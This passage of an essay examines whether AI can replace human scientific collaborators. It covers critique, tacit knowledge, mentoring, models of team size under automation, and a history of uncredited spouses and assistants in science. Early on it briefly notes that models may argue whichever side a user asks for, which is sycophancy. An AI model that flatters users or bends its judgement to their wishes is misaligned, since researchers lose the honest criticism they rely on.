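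Newer models have improved too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test, BrokenArXiv. Its instructions for writing problems state that models are now "incredibly good at refuting the false statements", so the test uses only false claims that were open questions until recently. The instructions give no error rate, but they suggest the percentages for 2025 models are out of date.

A researcher has to suspect that something might be wrong before asking a model for criticism, whereas a good colleague objects without being asked. A model that argues for whichever side the user requests may also find fault with correct work. A human refusal is informative partly because the person gives something up by refusing. A co-author who takes her name off a paper loses a publication, so the others have reason to think she means it. A researcher who dislikes a chatbot's objection, by contrast,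 can open a new conversation.

But people often fail to object. When Anderson and Kilduff watched groups solve mathematics problems, the first answer anyone suggested nearly always became the final one. Times Higher Education's *Common challenges in academic collaboration and how to overcome them* (2026) offers academics strategies for handling tensions over critique and hierarchy, which suggests that criticism does not come easily. Many scientists have never had a good critic, and for someone whose only reader offers nothing but praise, a model that catches most false lemmas is a large improvement.

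### Hands-on knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how a healthy cell culture looks or how tightly to fasten a part. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. The design had been published, but Collins found that nobody got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all dealt directly with people who already had a working laser.

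The published sources on the TEA laser were not enough to build one, and an LLM that had read them all would have had nothing else to go on. It could have helped with the calculations, but somebody would still have had to visit the other laboratory.

Large datasets also suggest that in-person contact matters. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) used 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from half a century to compare teams working in one place with teams spread across cities. The remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs in every field, in every period and at every team size. Their members were also less likely to help conceive ideas and design research when the knowledge involved was tacit.

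The study's idea of a breakthrough is a paper that replaces the work it builds on. Suppose later researchers cite a new paper but none of the papers in its reference list. This suggests that they no longer need the older work. If they cite both, the new paper has probably developed the older work without replacing it. The disruption score turns this into a number:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

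Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, *b* the number that cite both it and its references, and *c* the number that cite only its references. With *a* = 6, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2, the score is 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1.

Wu, Wang and Evans used the same score in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Small teams tended to disrupt earlier work, while large teams tended to develop it. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5 percent.

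If people working alone produce the most disruptive research, disruption is harder to use as an argument for colleagues, and an AI partner that lets more people work alone might be good for science. Lin et al. offer more support for colleagues, having found that teams working in the same place did more disruptive work than remote teams of the same size. But researchers choose both their team's size and its location, so neither study proves that these caused the difference. The disruption score also depends on the length of a paper's reference list. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the score even if the paper is just as original.

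Neither study tested AI partners. An AI partner resembles an extremely remote colleague in that it has never been in the laboratory, but it is available at any hour without a meeting. Its lack of hands-on knowledge matters less in mathematics, where most of a problem can be put into text, than in building a laser, which requires help from someone who has built one.

### Learning from the work

In *AI Can Produce Research. Who Will Produce Researchers?*, the economist Scott Wallsten writes, "I'm helping destroy the ladder I once climbed." Wallsten learned empirical research by struggling with raw data, making mistakes and having more experienced economists explain them. He later hired research assistants who learned the same way. In autumn 2026 he used AI assistants to finish a hundred-page study of rural broadband subsidies in two weeks, for a few hundred dollars. The AI assistants assembled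 data, wrote code, proposed statistical models and drafted text, and a second set checked the results by re-estimating them.

A project like this would once have taken Wallsten a year and several human assistants, who would have learned how to do research by working on it. He writes that AI eliminated that training on this project.

Cohen found that mentoring students almost always slows research down, so a supervisor who uses AI instead saves time. But the student's future employers and co-authors lose a trained colleague, and they had no say in the decision.

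Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model a similar problem in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation, and each makes the other more useful. People who make an effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to general knowledge, but they have no incentive to consider that benefit to others.

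Suppose an AI agent gives people good advice about their own situations. Their decisions improve at first, so they make less effort to learn and add less to the general stock of knowledge. As that stock shrinks, learning becomes less rewarding, and they make even less effort.

Suppose 100 researchers each add one unit of knowledge a year, and a tenth of the total stock of knowledge goes out of date annually. The stock settles at 1,000 units, where 100 units are added and 100 expire each year. If AI leads everyone to make half the effort, it settles at 500. If having only 500 units then discourages people from learning, the stock falls further.

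In the full model, general knowledge can eventually vanish if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort in response. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though each was right to use it. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for assuming that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption already looks wrong in mathematics, where OpenAI's August results added to general knowledge. The paper also points out that nobody has measured how readily people reduce their effort, which the model's prediction of collapse depends on. The available evidence includes a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. People who stop posting there may still be learning, but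 others can no longer read what they learn.

Even if AI produces plenty of general knowledge, somebody has to judge it. Wallsten mentions two finance professors who generated 380 manuscripts in about 12 hours, and argues that someone must recognise when a persuasive result rests on a misleading comparison, a skill he learned by making such mistakes himself. This claim seems the strongest of the five, because it holds even if an AI partner does every task on the current project better than a student would.

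Students don't necessarily have to learn by doing work that AI can do more cheaply. Wallsten thinks AI could also improve the apprenticeship, and a student with a patient AI tutor available at midnight may learn faster than one who waits a week for her supervisor. But supervisors now have to arrange training deliberately, whereas students used to get it by doing work their supervisors needed help with.

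### Answering for the result

Publishers' authorship rules already require a human to take responsibility for a paper. One argument for human colleagues is that several responsible people are better than one, because each co-author has a reputation to lose and so has a reason to check the work before signing it.

Human co-authors can fail badly at checking each other's work. While at Bell Labs around 2000, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön published a series of striking results on electronic materials, many of them with co-authors. In 2002 an investigating committee found that he had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. It cleared all of his co-authors of misconduct, but they had not detected that the data were false.

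Co-authors may each assume that someone else has checked the work. A scientist who works alone with AI has no co-author to rely on and will take all the blame for a mistake, so she has a stronger reason to check than any one member of a team, but she has less help doing it.

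## The case that AI reorganises teams without simply replacing them

The arguments for AI and for human colleagues both concern who should do a given piece of work. A third view is that AI can change how much work there is to do. Just as the ecologist studies more forests once her analysis is quicker, a laboratory may attempt more projects when AI makes them easier to carry out, and it may need extra people for whatever AI cannot do.

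Research assistants in economics are a good test because LLMs can now do much of their work. Economists usually thank their assistants by name. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) compared working papers by the same economist with and without a disclosure of AI use. The economists thanked an average of 0.83 assistants on papers without a disclosure, and about 0.55 more on papers with one. The difference was 0.68 when they had used AI for coding, data or analysis, but there was no clear difference when they had used it only for writing.

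Fourie's explanation is that economists widen their studies when the work takes less time. Suppose AI cuts an assistant's work on each dataset from 20 hours to 8. An economist who goes from two datasets to six then needs 48 hours of help instead of 40. If she goes to only four, she needs 32. The papers disclosing AI use were in fact about five pages longer, mostly because of longer appendices.

An ambitious project may also need both more assistants and more AI, without either causing the other. Acknowledgements also don't measure how many hours assistants worked. An assistant who once spent a year on one paper may now spend four months on each of three, and be thanked three times for the same amount of work. At the universities, central banks and other institutions in the study, the share of papers crediting any assistant stayed between 27 and 32 percent from 2022 to 2026, while AI disclosure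 rose from zero to about one paper in six. AI has not made assistants disappear from economics, but it is unclear whether economists are employing more of them.

### Why a team might grow and then shrink

In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie models a laboratory whose leader has a fixed amount of judgement, *C*, and directs an amount of execution, *X*. The laboratory's output is

*C*^(1 − *b*) × *X*^*b*

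Here *b*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to execution. If *b* is 0.6, 10 percent more execution raises output by nearly 6 percent. The gain is less than proportional because the leader has to spread her attention more thinly.

Before AI, team members do all the execution. AI then takes over a share *s* of the tasks at *r* times the human cost, so a unit of execution costs 1 − (1 − *r*)*s* times what it did before. For example, if AI does half the tasks at a tenth of the human cost, a unit costs 0.55 times as much as before.

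The laboratory expands until one more unit of execution is worth only what it costs. When *b* is 0.6, halving the cost makes the laboratory do about 5.7 times as much execution. People still do a share 1 − *s* of it, so the number of members, counting the number before AI as 1, is

(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)*s*)^(−1/(1 − *b*))

The table gives the results for *b* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, assuming there is no task that only humans can do. All values except the share automated are relative to their levels before AI.

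| Share of tasks automated | Cost of a unit of execution | Amount of execution | Team members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 92.6% | 0.167 | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 0.109 | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 316 | 0 |

Automating the first 1 percent of tasks takes away 1 percent of the members' work on each unit, but the lower cost makes the laboratory expand by 2.3 percent, so it needs slightly more people. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves the work left for people, while the laboratory expands by only 22 percent. Each further task automated removes a larger fraction of the remaining human work, and eventually expansion can no longer make up for it. The number of members therefore rises at most once and then falls, with the turning point at

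*s** = (*b* − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*))

In the example this is 0.5/0.54, or about 93 percent.

If *r* is at least as large as *b*, the team never grows. The time spent checking AI's work therefore matters, because a realistic *r* has to include it. Suppose checking raises the time needed for an AI task to half that needed for a human one. The turning point then comes when AI does a third of the tasks, and the team is only 5 percent larger than before AI.

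### Tasks that only people can do

Full automation leaves the leader working only with machines, but people remain on the team if even a few tasks always need a person. If 2 percent of tasks do, the team still peaks at 6.5 times its old size, but then shrinks to about 4.2 times instead of zero. If 10 percent do, automation stops before the team would start to shrink, so the team grows to about 6.4 times its old size and stays there.

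The threshold is 1 − *s**, or 7.4 percent in this example. Nobody can measure the human share of a field's tasks precisely enough to tell 0 from 2 percent, but in the model the laboratory is empty at 0 percent and four times its old size at 2 percent.

Cheaper AI lowers the share of tasks that people must do for a team to keep growing. If AI costs a hundredth as much as human labour, this dividing line falls to about 0.7 percent, so a field in which people must do 2 percent of the tasks would keep adding members. As the other tasks become cheaper, the laboratory does more research, and each unit of research still includes some work for a person.

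### A forecast for algebra and theoretical computer science

Fourie predicts that teams will peak first in fields with the least work that only people can do. As a rough measure of such work, Fourie used 120 abstracts from each of 30 fields to score how much of the field's research is physical. Algebra and number theory scored zero, as did theoretical computer science, while organic chemistry scored above 0.9. If teams in organic chemistry peaked first, that would be evidence against the prediction.

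Fourie estimates when the peak will occur using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. In the trend Fourie fits to these data, that length doubles about every four months. Fourie's model assumes that AI covers more research tasks as this length grows relative to the typical research task. If a typical research task takes a person eight hours, AI reaches the 93 percent turning point when it can complete tasks of about 100 hours at the same success rate.

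Fourie ran 20,000 combinations of assumptions to forecast when team size will peak in these two fields. If researchers adopt AI as soon as it is capable, the median peak comes early in 2027. Allowing a realistic six months to two years for adoption and publication moves it to about the middle of 2028.

Both dates depend on AI's progress on software carrying over to research, and on researchers handing over nearly all the tasks AI could do. In an early 2026 survey that Fourie cites, only 20 percent of 1,260 quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents. When Fourie instead assumed that researchers would eventually use AI for between 80 and 100 percent of the tasks it could do, team size peaked in only about half the runs. The paper's conclusion rules out a peak if AI use stays below 80 percent. This is slightly too strong, because the appendix gives an 11 percent chance of a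 peak at 80 percent, and in some runs the turning point is as low as 75 percent.

Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on team size through 2025, but the model also predicts no detectable effect for the years before most researchers used AI tools. The planned test uses records up to the end of 2029. Even then, author lists may not show that a laboratory has grown, because it can run more projects with the same number of authors on each paper.

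### Who pays for the bigger laboratory

The growth in the example depends on money. At its peak the laboratory spends nearly 15 times as much on execution as it did before AI, which the model allows because the extra output is worth the cost. A drug company might raise that money, but a university laboratory usually has a fixed grant.

Under the same assumptions but with a fixed budget for execution, the team shrinks from the start. It falls to 0.91 times its original size when AI does half the tasks, and to 0.44 times at 93 percent, where the other laboratory's team size peaks. The laboratory can do more as tasks get cheaper, but never enough to keep everyone employed. So whether AI adds people to academic teams depends heavily on whether funders pay for more research when research gets cheaper, which is probably the weakest point in the case for growth.

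In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which holds the amount of work fixed, the fastest team shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 with AI agents that work ten times as fast. Part of this drop comes from assuming that faster agents make coordination harder. Without that assumption, the fastest team would still shrink to about 32.

Fourie also holds wages fixed. If every laboratory tries to hire at once, salaries should rise. In the example with half the tasks automated, a 20 percent pay rise would leave the team at about 1.5 times its original size instead of 2.2. Pay matters less if graduate students or postdocs have fellowships, because a laboratory may then keep people its own budget could not support.

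### AI as a search aid

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a chapter with the same title as Google's study, *AI in Science*, treat research as a search through combinations. Twenty existing ideas can be combined in more than a million ways, and a chemist looking for a drug has far more possible molecules to choose from than anyone could test. AI helps by suggesting which combinations to try.

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. Human judgement plays a part at every stage. For a new drug, somebody has to decide which disease matters, whether the proposed explanation makes sense, how much safety to give up for effectiveness, and whether a surprising result is real. They expect AI to help most with design, where there are often plenty of past examples to learn from, and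 less with questions and ideas, where there may be very little data.

AI can help scientists while reducing the number a project needs. Suppose one candidate molecule in a thousand works, and each scientist can test 50 a year. Finding a drug within a year takes about 20 scientists on average. If AI improves the odds to one in a hundred, it takes two. Agrawal and colleagues note in a footnote that better design or testing shrinks the team, while better questions and ideas leave its size unchanged. The other 18 scientists keep their jobs only if the laboratory takes on more projects, which require good questions.

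### The slowest step

Steps that AI does not speed up can limit the whole project. Agrawal and colleagues' formula multiplies the productivity of the four stages together, so a tenfold improvement in design makes research ten times as productive, however slow the testing is. The formula understates this limit when one step has to wait for another. If a biologist spends four months planning and analysing and eight months growing cells, each project takes a year. If AI did all the planning and analysis instantly, each project would still take eight months, so she could finish only one and a half times as many.

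They cite a similar estimate for the whole economy by Chad Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who proposed the burden of knowledge). Cognitive work accounts for roughly a third of GDP, and Jones estimates that automating all of it without limit would raise output by only 50 percent.

Bottlenecks limit what AI can achieve, but they can also create jobs. The biologist's laboratory now has more experiments planned than it can run, so it might hire people to run more of them in parallel. The tasks that only people can do in Fourie's model are bottlenecks of this kind, because the laboratory can hire more people to do them, though hiring cannot make the cells grow faster.

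AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Before it, biologists relied on slow experiments to determine these shapes. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that biologists have continued to publish experimentally determined structures at the same rate as before AlphaFold's release in 2021. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) reports that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted such structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher, but their publication rate rose by only 2.5 percent. These researchers chose to use AlphaFold 2, though, and may have been more active anyway.

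Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* studies laboratories that were competing in a protein-prediction contest when AlphaFold far outperformed them. The hypothesis was that generalist laboratories would shrink, while specialists would grow and hire more computer scientists. Agrawal and colleagues report that the specialists did grow, but by hiring biologists to check and interpret the predictions. The specialists stayed in work even though AlphaFold had solved their problem. However, AlphaFold does one job extremely well, and an LLM that can also plan the experiment and interpret the result might leave fewer openings for people.

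### Who does what inside the team

AI can also change a team without changing its size. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examined 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025, all of which list what each author contributed. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the number of people sharing each task fell below its earlier trend, especially in developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Authors also took on a narrower range of tasks, and their tasks overlapped less with those of their co-authors.

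The changes were concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together, while teams of former co-authors changed little. This fits the idea that old habits slow reorganisation, but Bianchini and Coroama infer AI's role from the timing of the changes and do not know which teams used it.

Less overlap saves time but also removes a check. If two people used to write the code for a paper and now one does it with an LLM, the paper has as many authors as before, but perhaps only one of them has read the code. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a related problem in a small pilot. The AI produced material faster than the researchers could evaluate it together, and their private sessions with the AI made it harder to keep a shared understanding of the project.

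The leader in Fourie's example has a worse version of this problem. At the peak she directs 88 times as much execution with the same attention. The model represents this limit as diminishing returns, so the extra work is worth less but never harmful. A real leader who has a minute for each analysis instead of an hour and a half may approve something false.

### If judgement does not stay human

Wallsten's judgement is also unlikely to stay fixed. If AI made it twice as good, she would want twice as much execution and twice as many laboratory members, at any level of automation below 100 percent. But if AI takes over the work through which people like her learned judgement, the next generation of leaders may have less of it and therefore run smaller laboratories.

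In work published in March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues assume that good judgement across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for perhaps ten years. Recent results in mathematics already cast doubt on this. They divide a mathematician's work into choosing a conjecture, finding an idea for a proof, designing the proof and verifying it. Lean already handled much of the verification. OpenAI described its August proofs as generated entirely by AI, so in those cases AI also found the ideas and designed the proofs.

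The remaining tasks are choosing the conjecture and deciding whether the result matters. Proofs of well-known open problems are weak evidence that AI can do either, because mathematicians had already decided those problems were worth solving.

If AI also learns to choose problems well, Fourie's leader loses her special position, but that does not mean there will be fewer scientists. A doctoral student who could get both judgement and execution from AI could start her own laboratory instead of joining someone else's.

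## What spouses and close colleagues contributed

If past collaborators mainly helped with the workload, AI can already do much of what they did. The case for human colleagues is stronger if those collaborators also criticized the work and contributed ideas. For some partnerships, historians can tell what each partner contributed from the notebooks, letters or drafts they left.

Many of these partners were wives. For a long time, marriage was the only acceptable way for a woman to get access to the tools, space and colleagues needed for science, according to the description of *Creative Couples in the Sciences*, a 1996 collection of historians' essays. The husband gained a skilled, unpaid partner, and the wife got to do science, though often without full credit or the chance to move to a better job. *For Better or For Worse?* (2012), a later collection, treats collaboration between couples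 as a process that varies, which is a good reason not to assign each person a single role.

### Wives who kept the notebooks

Marie-Anne Paulze was 13 when she married the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier in 1771. Most chemists then believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier came to believe that burning takes up the part of the air now called oxygen.

Lavoisier's laboratory notebooks from 1772 to 1788 fill fourteen volumes. Francesca Antonelli studied the handwriting in them for a book that Fagnani reviews in *Scrivere e sperimentare* (2023). His wife, Paulze-Lavoisier, began by indexing the first volume in 1773. From January 1777, he recorded each experiment's title, weights and measures, while she described how the whole experiment went. She rarely wrote "I", though he and his colleagues often did.

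In *Mme. Lavoisier* (American Scientist, 2002), the chemist Roald Hoffmann reports that Marie-Anne Lavoisier sometimes wrote the plan for the day's experiments. We can't tell from the handwriting whether she chose the experiments herself or took dictation.

She also knew English, which Lavoisier found difficult. When the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan published a defence of phlogiston in 1787, she translated it into French so that Lavoisier and his allies could answer it in notes. Jacques (2026), in *Marie-Anne Paulze (1758-1836), épouse Lavoisier (1771-1794)*, credits her with the largest share of the work. The first edition did not name her, although she wrote its preface. It also contained a few translator's notes that briefly refuted Kirwan. If she wrote them, she was a critic as well as a translator, but nobody knows whether she did. The manuscript is missing, and in the manuscript of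 a later Kirwan translation the notes are in Lavoisier's hand (Kawashima, *Paulze-Lavoisier, Marie-Anne-Pierette*).

Marie-Anne Lavoisier engraved and signed the 13 plates of apparatus in her husband Antoine's 1789 textbook. Hoffmann considers the plates entirely her work. Jacques thinks another chemist, Jean-Henri Hassenfratz, made the preparatory drawings, and cites an August 1788 letter in which Hassenfratz reported on his progress.

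She also tried to win over Lavoisier's opponents. In March 1788 the Lavoisiers staged a series of experiments to convert the Italian physicist Marsilio Landriani, but he remained unconvinced. They did persuade the Swiss scientist Horace-Bénédict de Saussure, who wrote to her that she had removed his doubts. Despite this work, she never published a scientific paper in her own name.

The British astronomer William Huggins studied the chemistry of stars by splitting their light into colours. He relied on a neighbour, the chemist William Allen Miller, to confirm important observations until Miller died in 1870. In 1875 Huggins married Margaret Lindsay, whom he described as "an able and enthusiastic assistant" (quoted in Becker, 2011, *An able assistant*).

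Most people believed him until Becker read the observatory's notebooks, according to Linda Hall Library's *Margaret Lindsay Huggins*. Margaret kept those notebooks. She recorded her own observations and ideas as well as her husband's, and distinguished between the two, according to an American Astronomical Society review of Becker's book. So she was a source of ideas and a second observer, as Miller had been. She became co-author of some of her husband's most significant papers, though even then he put it as "I have added the name of Mrs. Huggins", a line Becker quotes in *A scientific lady*.

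### Partners who supplied ideas

Marie Curie began studying the rays that uranium gives off in 1897, for her doctorate. She found that their strength depended on how much uranium a sample contained, whatever it was combined with, and concluded that the rays came from the atoms themselves. If so, an ore that gave off more radiation than its uranium could explain had to contain some other radioactive element. Her husband Pierre put aside his research on crystals to help her look for it. Ogilvie writes in *Marie Curie and her fellow scientists* (2017) that Pierre contributed a broad knowledge of physics and skill in designing instruments.

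Marie Curie had the central idea, and her husband Pierre joined her project as a specialist. Historians can be confident about this partly because the Curies carefully recorded it. Helena Pycior, an editor of *Creative Couples in the Sciences*, found that they had a publication policy, which the American Physical Society describes. Under it, Marie published some papers alone, and the joint papers identified her independent contributions.

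Many of their contemporaries still thought Pierre was the genius. Ogilvie names the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who attributed Marie's success to hard work. In 1903 Henri Poincaré's *Nomination for Nobel Prize in Physics* listed only Pierre and Henri Becquerel, the discoverer of uranium's rays. The American Institute of Physics' *Recognition and Disappointment* recounts that a Swedish mathematician warned Pierre of the omission, and Pierre replied that he wished to be considered together with his wife. It helped that Charles Bouchard's nomination named all three, and they shared the prize.

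Gerty and Carl Cori worked out much of how the body uses sugar, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1947. The Irish Times' *Carl and Gerty Cori* (2024) quotes a colleague who remembered that Gerty came up with extraordinary ideas and Carl turned them into concrete questions. Carl, in his *Banquet speech* (1947), called their efforts "largely complementary" and said that neither would have got as far alone. He would be expected to say so at a Nobel banquet, but the colleague had less reason to flatter them. The couple published 50 papers together during eight years in Buffalo, according to *Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 1947*, so it would be difficult to tell from the papers alone who contributed what.

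The National Library of Medicine's *Biography* reports that Cornell and Toronto both tried to recruit Carl Cori while refusing to hire his wife, Gerty, and that academics at Rochester warned her she might ruin his career. When Washington University made Carl a department head in 1931, its rules barred two members of one family from holding faculty posts. It hired Gerty as a researcher at a tenth of his salary, and she did not become a full professor until 1947. Such rules were common in American universities, and the University of Sussex's *IR's 'Power Couples'* (2019) notes that they often kept academics' wives out of work.

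Esther Lederberg's share of the credit is harder to settle. In 1952 she and her husband Joshua published a technique called replica plating. A scientist presses velvet onto a dish of bacterial colonies and then onto fresh dishes, so that the same colonies grow in the same positions on each. If a fresh dish contains an antibiotic, the survivors show which of the original colonies were resistant before exposure to the drug. Esther had also discovered lambda phage, a virus that became a standard tool of genetics.

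Joshua Lederberg shared the 1958 Nobel Prize with George Beadle and Edward Tatum, and the committee left out his wife, Esther. Her papers show that she contributed ideas as well as skilled experimental work. But Joshua's best-known discovery, that bacteria can exchange genes, came from work he published with Tatum in 1946, before he married her. She has a good claim to a share of the credit for the work that followed.

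### Mileva Marić and Albert Einstein

Mileva Marić studied physics with Albert Einstein in Zurich and married him in 1903. Two years later he published the papers that made him famous, including the one on special relativity. Some writers believe she helped create the theory, while many historians of physics think she made no significant contribution to it.

The main evidence that Mileva Marić contributed to Einstein's work is in his letters, one of which refers to "our" work on relative motion. She could certainly discuss physics with him, having received the same physics grade as he did in the intermediate examinations. Relatives remembered the couple talking about physics after they married, and their son Hans Albert said he had seen them working at the same table in the evenings. The Russian physicist Abram Joffe later attributed the 1905 papers to "Einstein-Marity", which includes a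 form of her surname.

John Stachel, a historian who studied the letters, counted more than a dozen places where Einstein called the work on moving bodies his own, compared with one where he called it "our" work. The letters date from at least four years before the papers. Only two of Marić's replies to letters about his latest ideas survive, and neither mentions those ideas. Joffe also described the author as one person, an official at the patent office in Bern, which fits only Albert. Hans Albert, whose memory of the table is part of the case for Marić, also said that his mother gave up her scientific ambitions when she married.

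The letters between Einstein and Marić are good evidence about their student years but not about 1905, when they lived together and had little reason to write to each other. They could have discussed relativity every night without leaving a written record. Marić may well have been a critic or a sounding board, but no surviving evidence shows that she had the central ideas, and she left no notebooks like those of Margaret Huggins.

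In the relativity paper, Einstein thanked Michele Besso, a friend and colleague at the patent office, for several valuable suggestions. By his later account, he brought the problem to Besso one day in 1905, talked it through, and returned the next day having solved it. Without the acknowledgment and that account, Besso's contribution would be as hard to assess as Marić's.

### Colleagues who argued, and some who stopped

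The mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood wrote about a hundred papers together. Their friend Harald Bohr recorded their four rules. What one wrote to the other did not have to be right. The recipient did not have to answer it, or even read it. They should preferably not think about the same detail at the same time. It did not matter if one of them had contributed nothing to a paper that carried both names. The rules removed most of the work of coordinating and any reason to argue about credit. Littlewood recalled that he usually built the logical skeleton of a paper and Hardy wrote it up.

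Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky were psychologists who studied how people misjudge probabilities. In an autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, Kahneman recalled that they did nearly all their joint work in each other's company, including the drafting, and discussed every disagreement until both were satisfied. They tossed a coin to decide whose name went first on their first paper, and took turns after that. They did their research by talking, though an economist would count most of those hours as coordination. Kahneman saw little point in asking who had thought of what.

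In 1978 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky moved to universities in different cities, and Tversky received more of the honours. Michael Lewis describes in *The Undoing Project* (2016) how Kahneman came to resent the difference and, in 1996, told Tversky that they were no longer friends. A few days later Tversky told him that he was dying. Kahneman received a Nobel Prize in 2002 for work that they had largely done together, which Tversky could not share because the prize is not awarded to people who have died.

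James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, criticised each other freely. Crick later called politeness "the poison of all good collaboration in science". But two of the most useful criticisms came from outside the pair. In 1951 they built a model with three strands, and Rosalind Franklin, an expert on X-ray images of DNA at King's College London, saw at once that it was wrong. In 1953 Watson was trying to fit the parts of the molecule together using shapes from textbooks. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told him those shapes were wrong. With the right ones, the parts soon fitted. Watson and Crick thanked Donohue in their paper for his advice and criticism.

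Franklin had nobody like Crick to talk to. The head of her laboratory had let her believe that the X-ray work on DNA was hers, while her colleague Maurice Wilkins thought she had come to join his project, and the two barely spoke. Watson and Crick had her data as well as each other to talk to, so their success doesn't show that good conversation mattered more than good data. Wilkins had shown Watson one of her group's best X-ray images without telling her. Wilkins shared the 1962 Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick, four years after Franklin died.

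### The Matilda effect

In 1993 the historian Margaret Rossiter coined the term "Matilda effect" for the tendency to overlook women's scientific work or credit it to men. She named it after Matilda Joslyn Gage, who had described the problem in the nineteenth century. Rossiter was adapting the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for famous scientists getting more credit than obscure ones for similar work. Merton had drawn heavily on data that Harriet Zuckerman collected, but credited her only in the notes. He later married her and admitted that she should have been his co-author.

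*Four women whose pioneering contributions to science have been largely overlooked* (Thomann and Batut, 2026) describes Hilde Mangold, a doctoral student of Hans Spemann in Germany. She transplanted tissue between more than 250 newt embryos, of which six survived. The grafts made the host embryo begin growing a second body. Spemann insisted on being first author of the resulting paper, which he had not done with his male students. Mangold died in 1924, and Spemann won the Nobel Prize in 1935. In his Nobel lecture, he mentioned her twice and her husband, who also worked with Spemann, seven times.

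The effect distorts the evidence about roles. Contemporaries who assumed that a woman was helping described her ideas as help, so old accounts overstate how many collaborators contributed labor but no ideas. Ross and colleagues found that today's teams still credit women less. In their survey of 2,297 authors, women reported slightly more kinds of contribution per paper than men (6.34 against 6.11), though the difference could be due to chance.

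However, a missing name does not by itself prove the effect. When Victor Ambros won a Nobel Prize in 2024, the committee congratulated him in a post that also named his wife, Rosalind Lee, as first author of a paper it had cited. New Statesman's *Marie Curie's modest revolution* (2024) reports that people replied asking whether she had been unfairly overlooked. Her being first author is a good reason to ask, but it does not show which author had the idea.

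### Typing, computing and keeping house

Much of the help scientists received was not the kind that wins prizes. Marie Pasteur took dictation for her husband Louis. Caroline Herschel kept house for her brother, the astronomer William Herschel, and learned his interests well enough to carry out his work for him, as Mulligan describes in *Caroline Herschel's Bills & Receipts*. She later discovered several comets herself. In 2017 the literary scholar Bruce Holsinger collected book acknowledgements in which academics thanked their wives for typing the manuscript, often without naming them.

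Whatever Mileva Marić contributed to relativity, she also looked after a baby in 1905 while her husband, Albert Einstein, wrote physics papers outside office hours. Nobody has measured how much research this kind of domestic work made possible. It gave scientists time more than knowledge, and those without a wife or servant had to find that time elsewhere.

Some institutions hired people to provide the same help. In the late nineteenth century, the Harvard observatory employed women as "computers", who did calculations by hand. Edwardian Promenade's *Edwardian Women in STEM* reports that the observatory's director, Edward Pickering, paid them half what male computers earned. He reasoned that a skilled observer should never spend time on something a cheaper assistant could do equally well, an argument people now make for using AI.

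Assistants also made discoveries. Henrietta Leavitt was employed at Harvard to find and measure stars of changing brightness on photographic plates. She saw that the brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle, which gave astronomers a way to measure distances across the universe. Edward Pickering, the observatory's director, signed the 1912 announcement, but he stated in its first sentence that Leavitt had prepared it.

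Computer programming began in much the same way. For *Illuminating Women's Hidden Contribution to Historical Theoretical Population Genetics*, Dung, López and colleagues read the acknowledgements of 883 articles that one journal published between 1970 and 1990, looking for people who were thanked for programming but not named as authors. This table leaves out people whose gender the researchers could not determine.

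| | Women | Men | Share who were women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, 1970–1990 | 80 | 998 | 7.4% |
| Thanked programmers, 1970–1990 | 19 | 25 | 43.2% |
| Authors, 1970s only | 38 | 502 | 7.0% |
| Thanked programmers, 1970s only | 17 | 12 | 58.6% |

About one in five of the women in these counts appears as a thanked programmer, compared with one in forty of the men. The numbers of programmers are small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Men who programmed often went without authorship too, so much of the gap comes from women having the jobs that did not lead to authorship. Emilia Huerta-Sánchez, one of the researchers, says in Brown University's *New study reveals the 'Hidden Figures' of computational biology* (2019) that it was common practice not to consider women programmers for authorship. By the 1980s the practice of thanking programmers was fading, probably because graduate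 students and academics, who did get their names on the papers, had taken over the programming.

A 1975 article thanks "Mrs. M. Wu" for numerical work, especially computing a table. The article introduced a standard way to estimate genetic diversity and had more than 3,400 citations by 2019. Margaret Wu told Dung and colleagues that her work as a programmer included devising algorithms and developing statistical estimators. She later earned a doctorate and joined the University of Melbourne.

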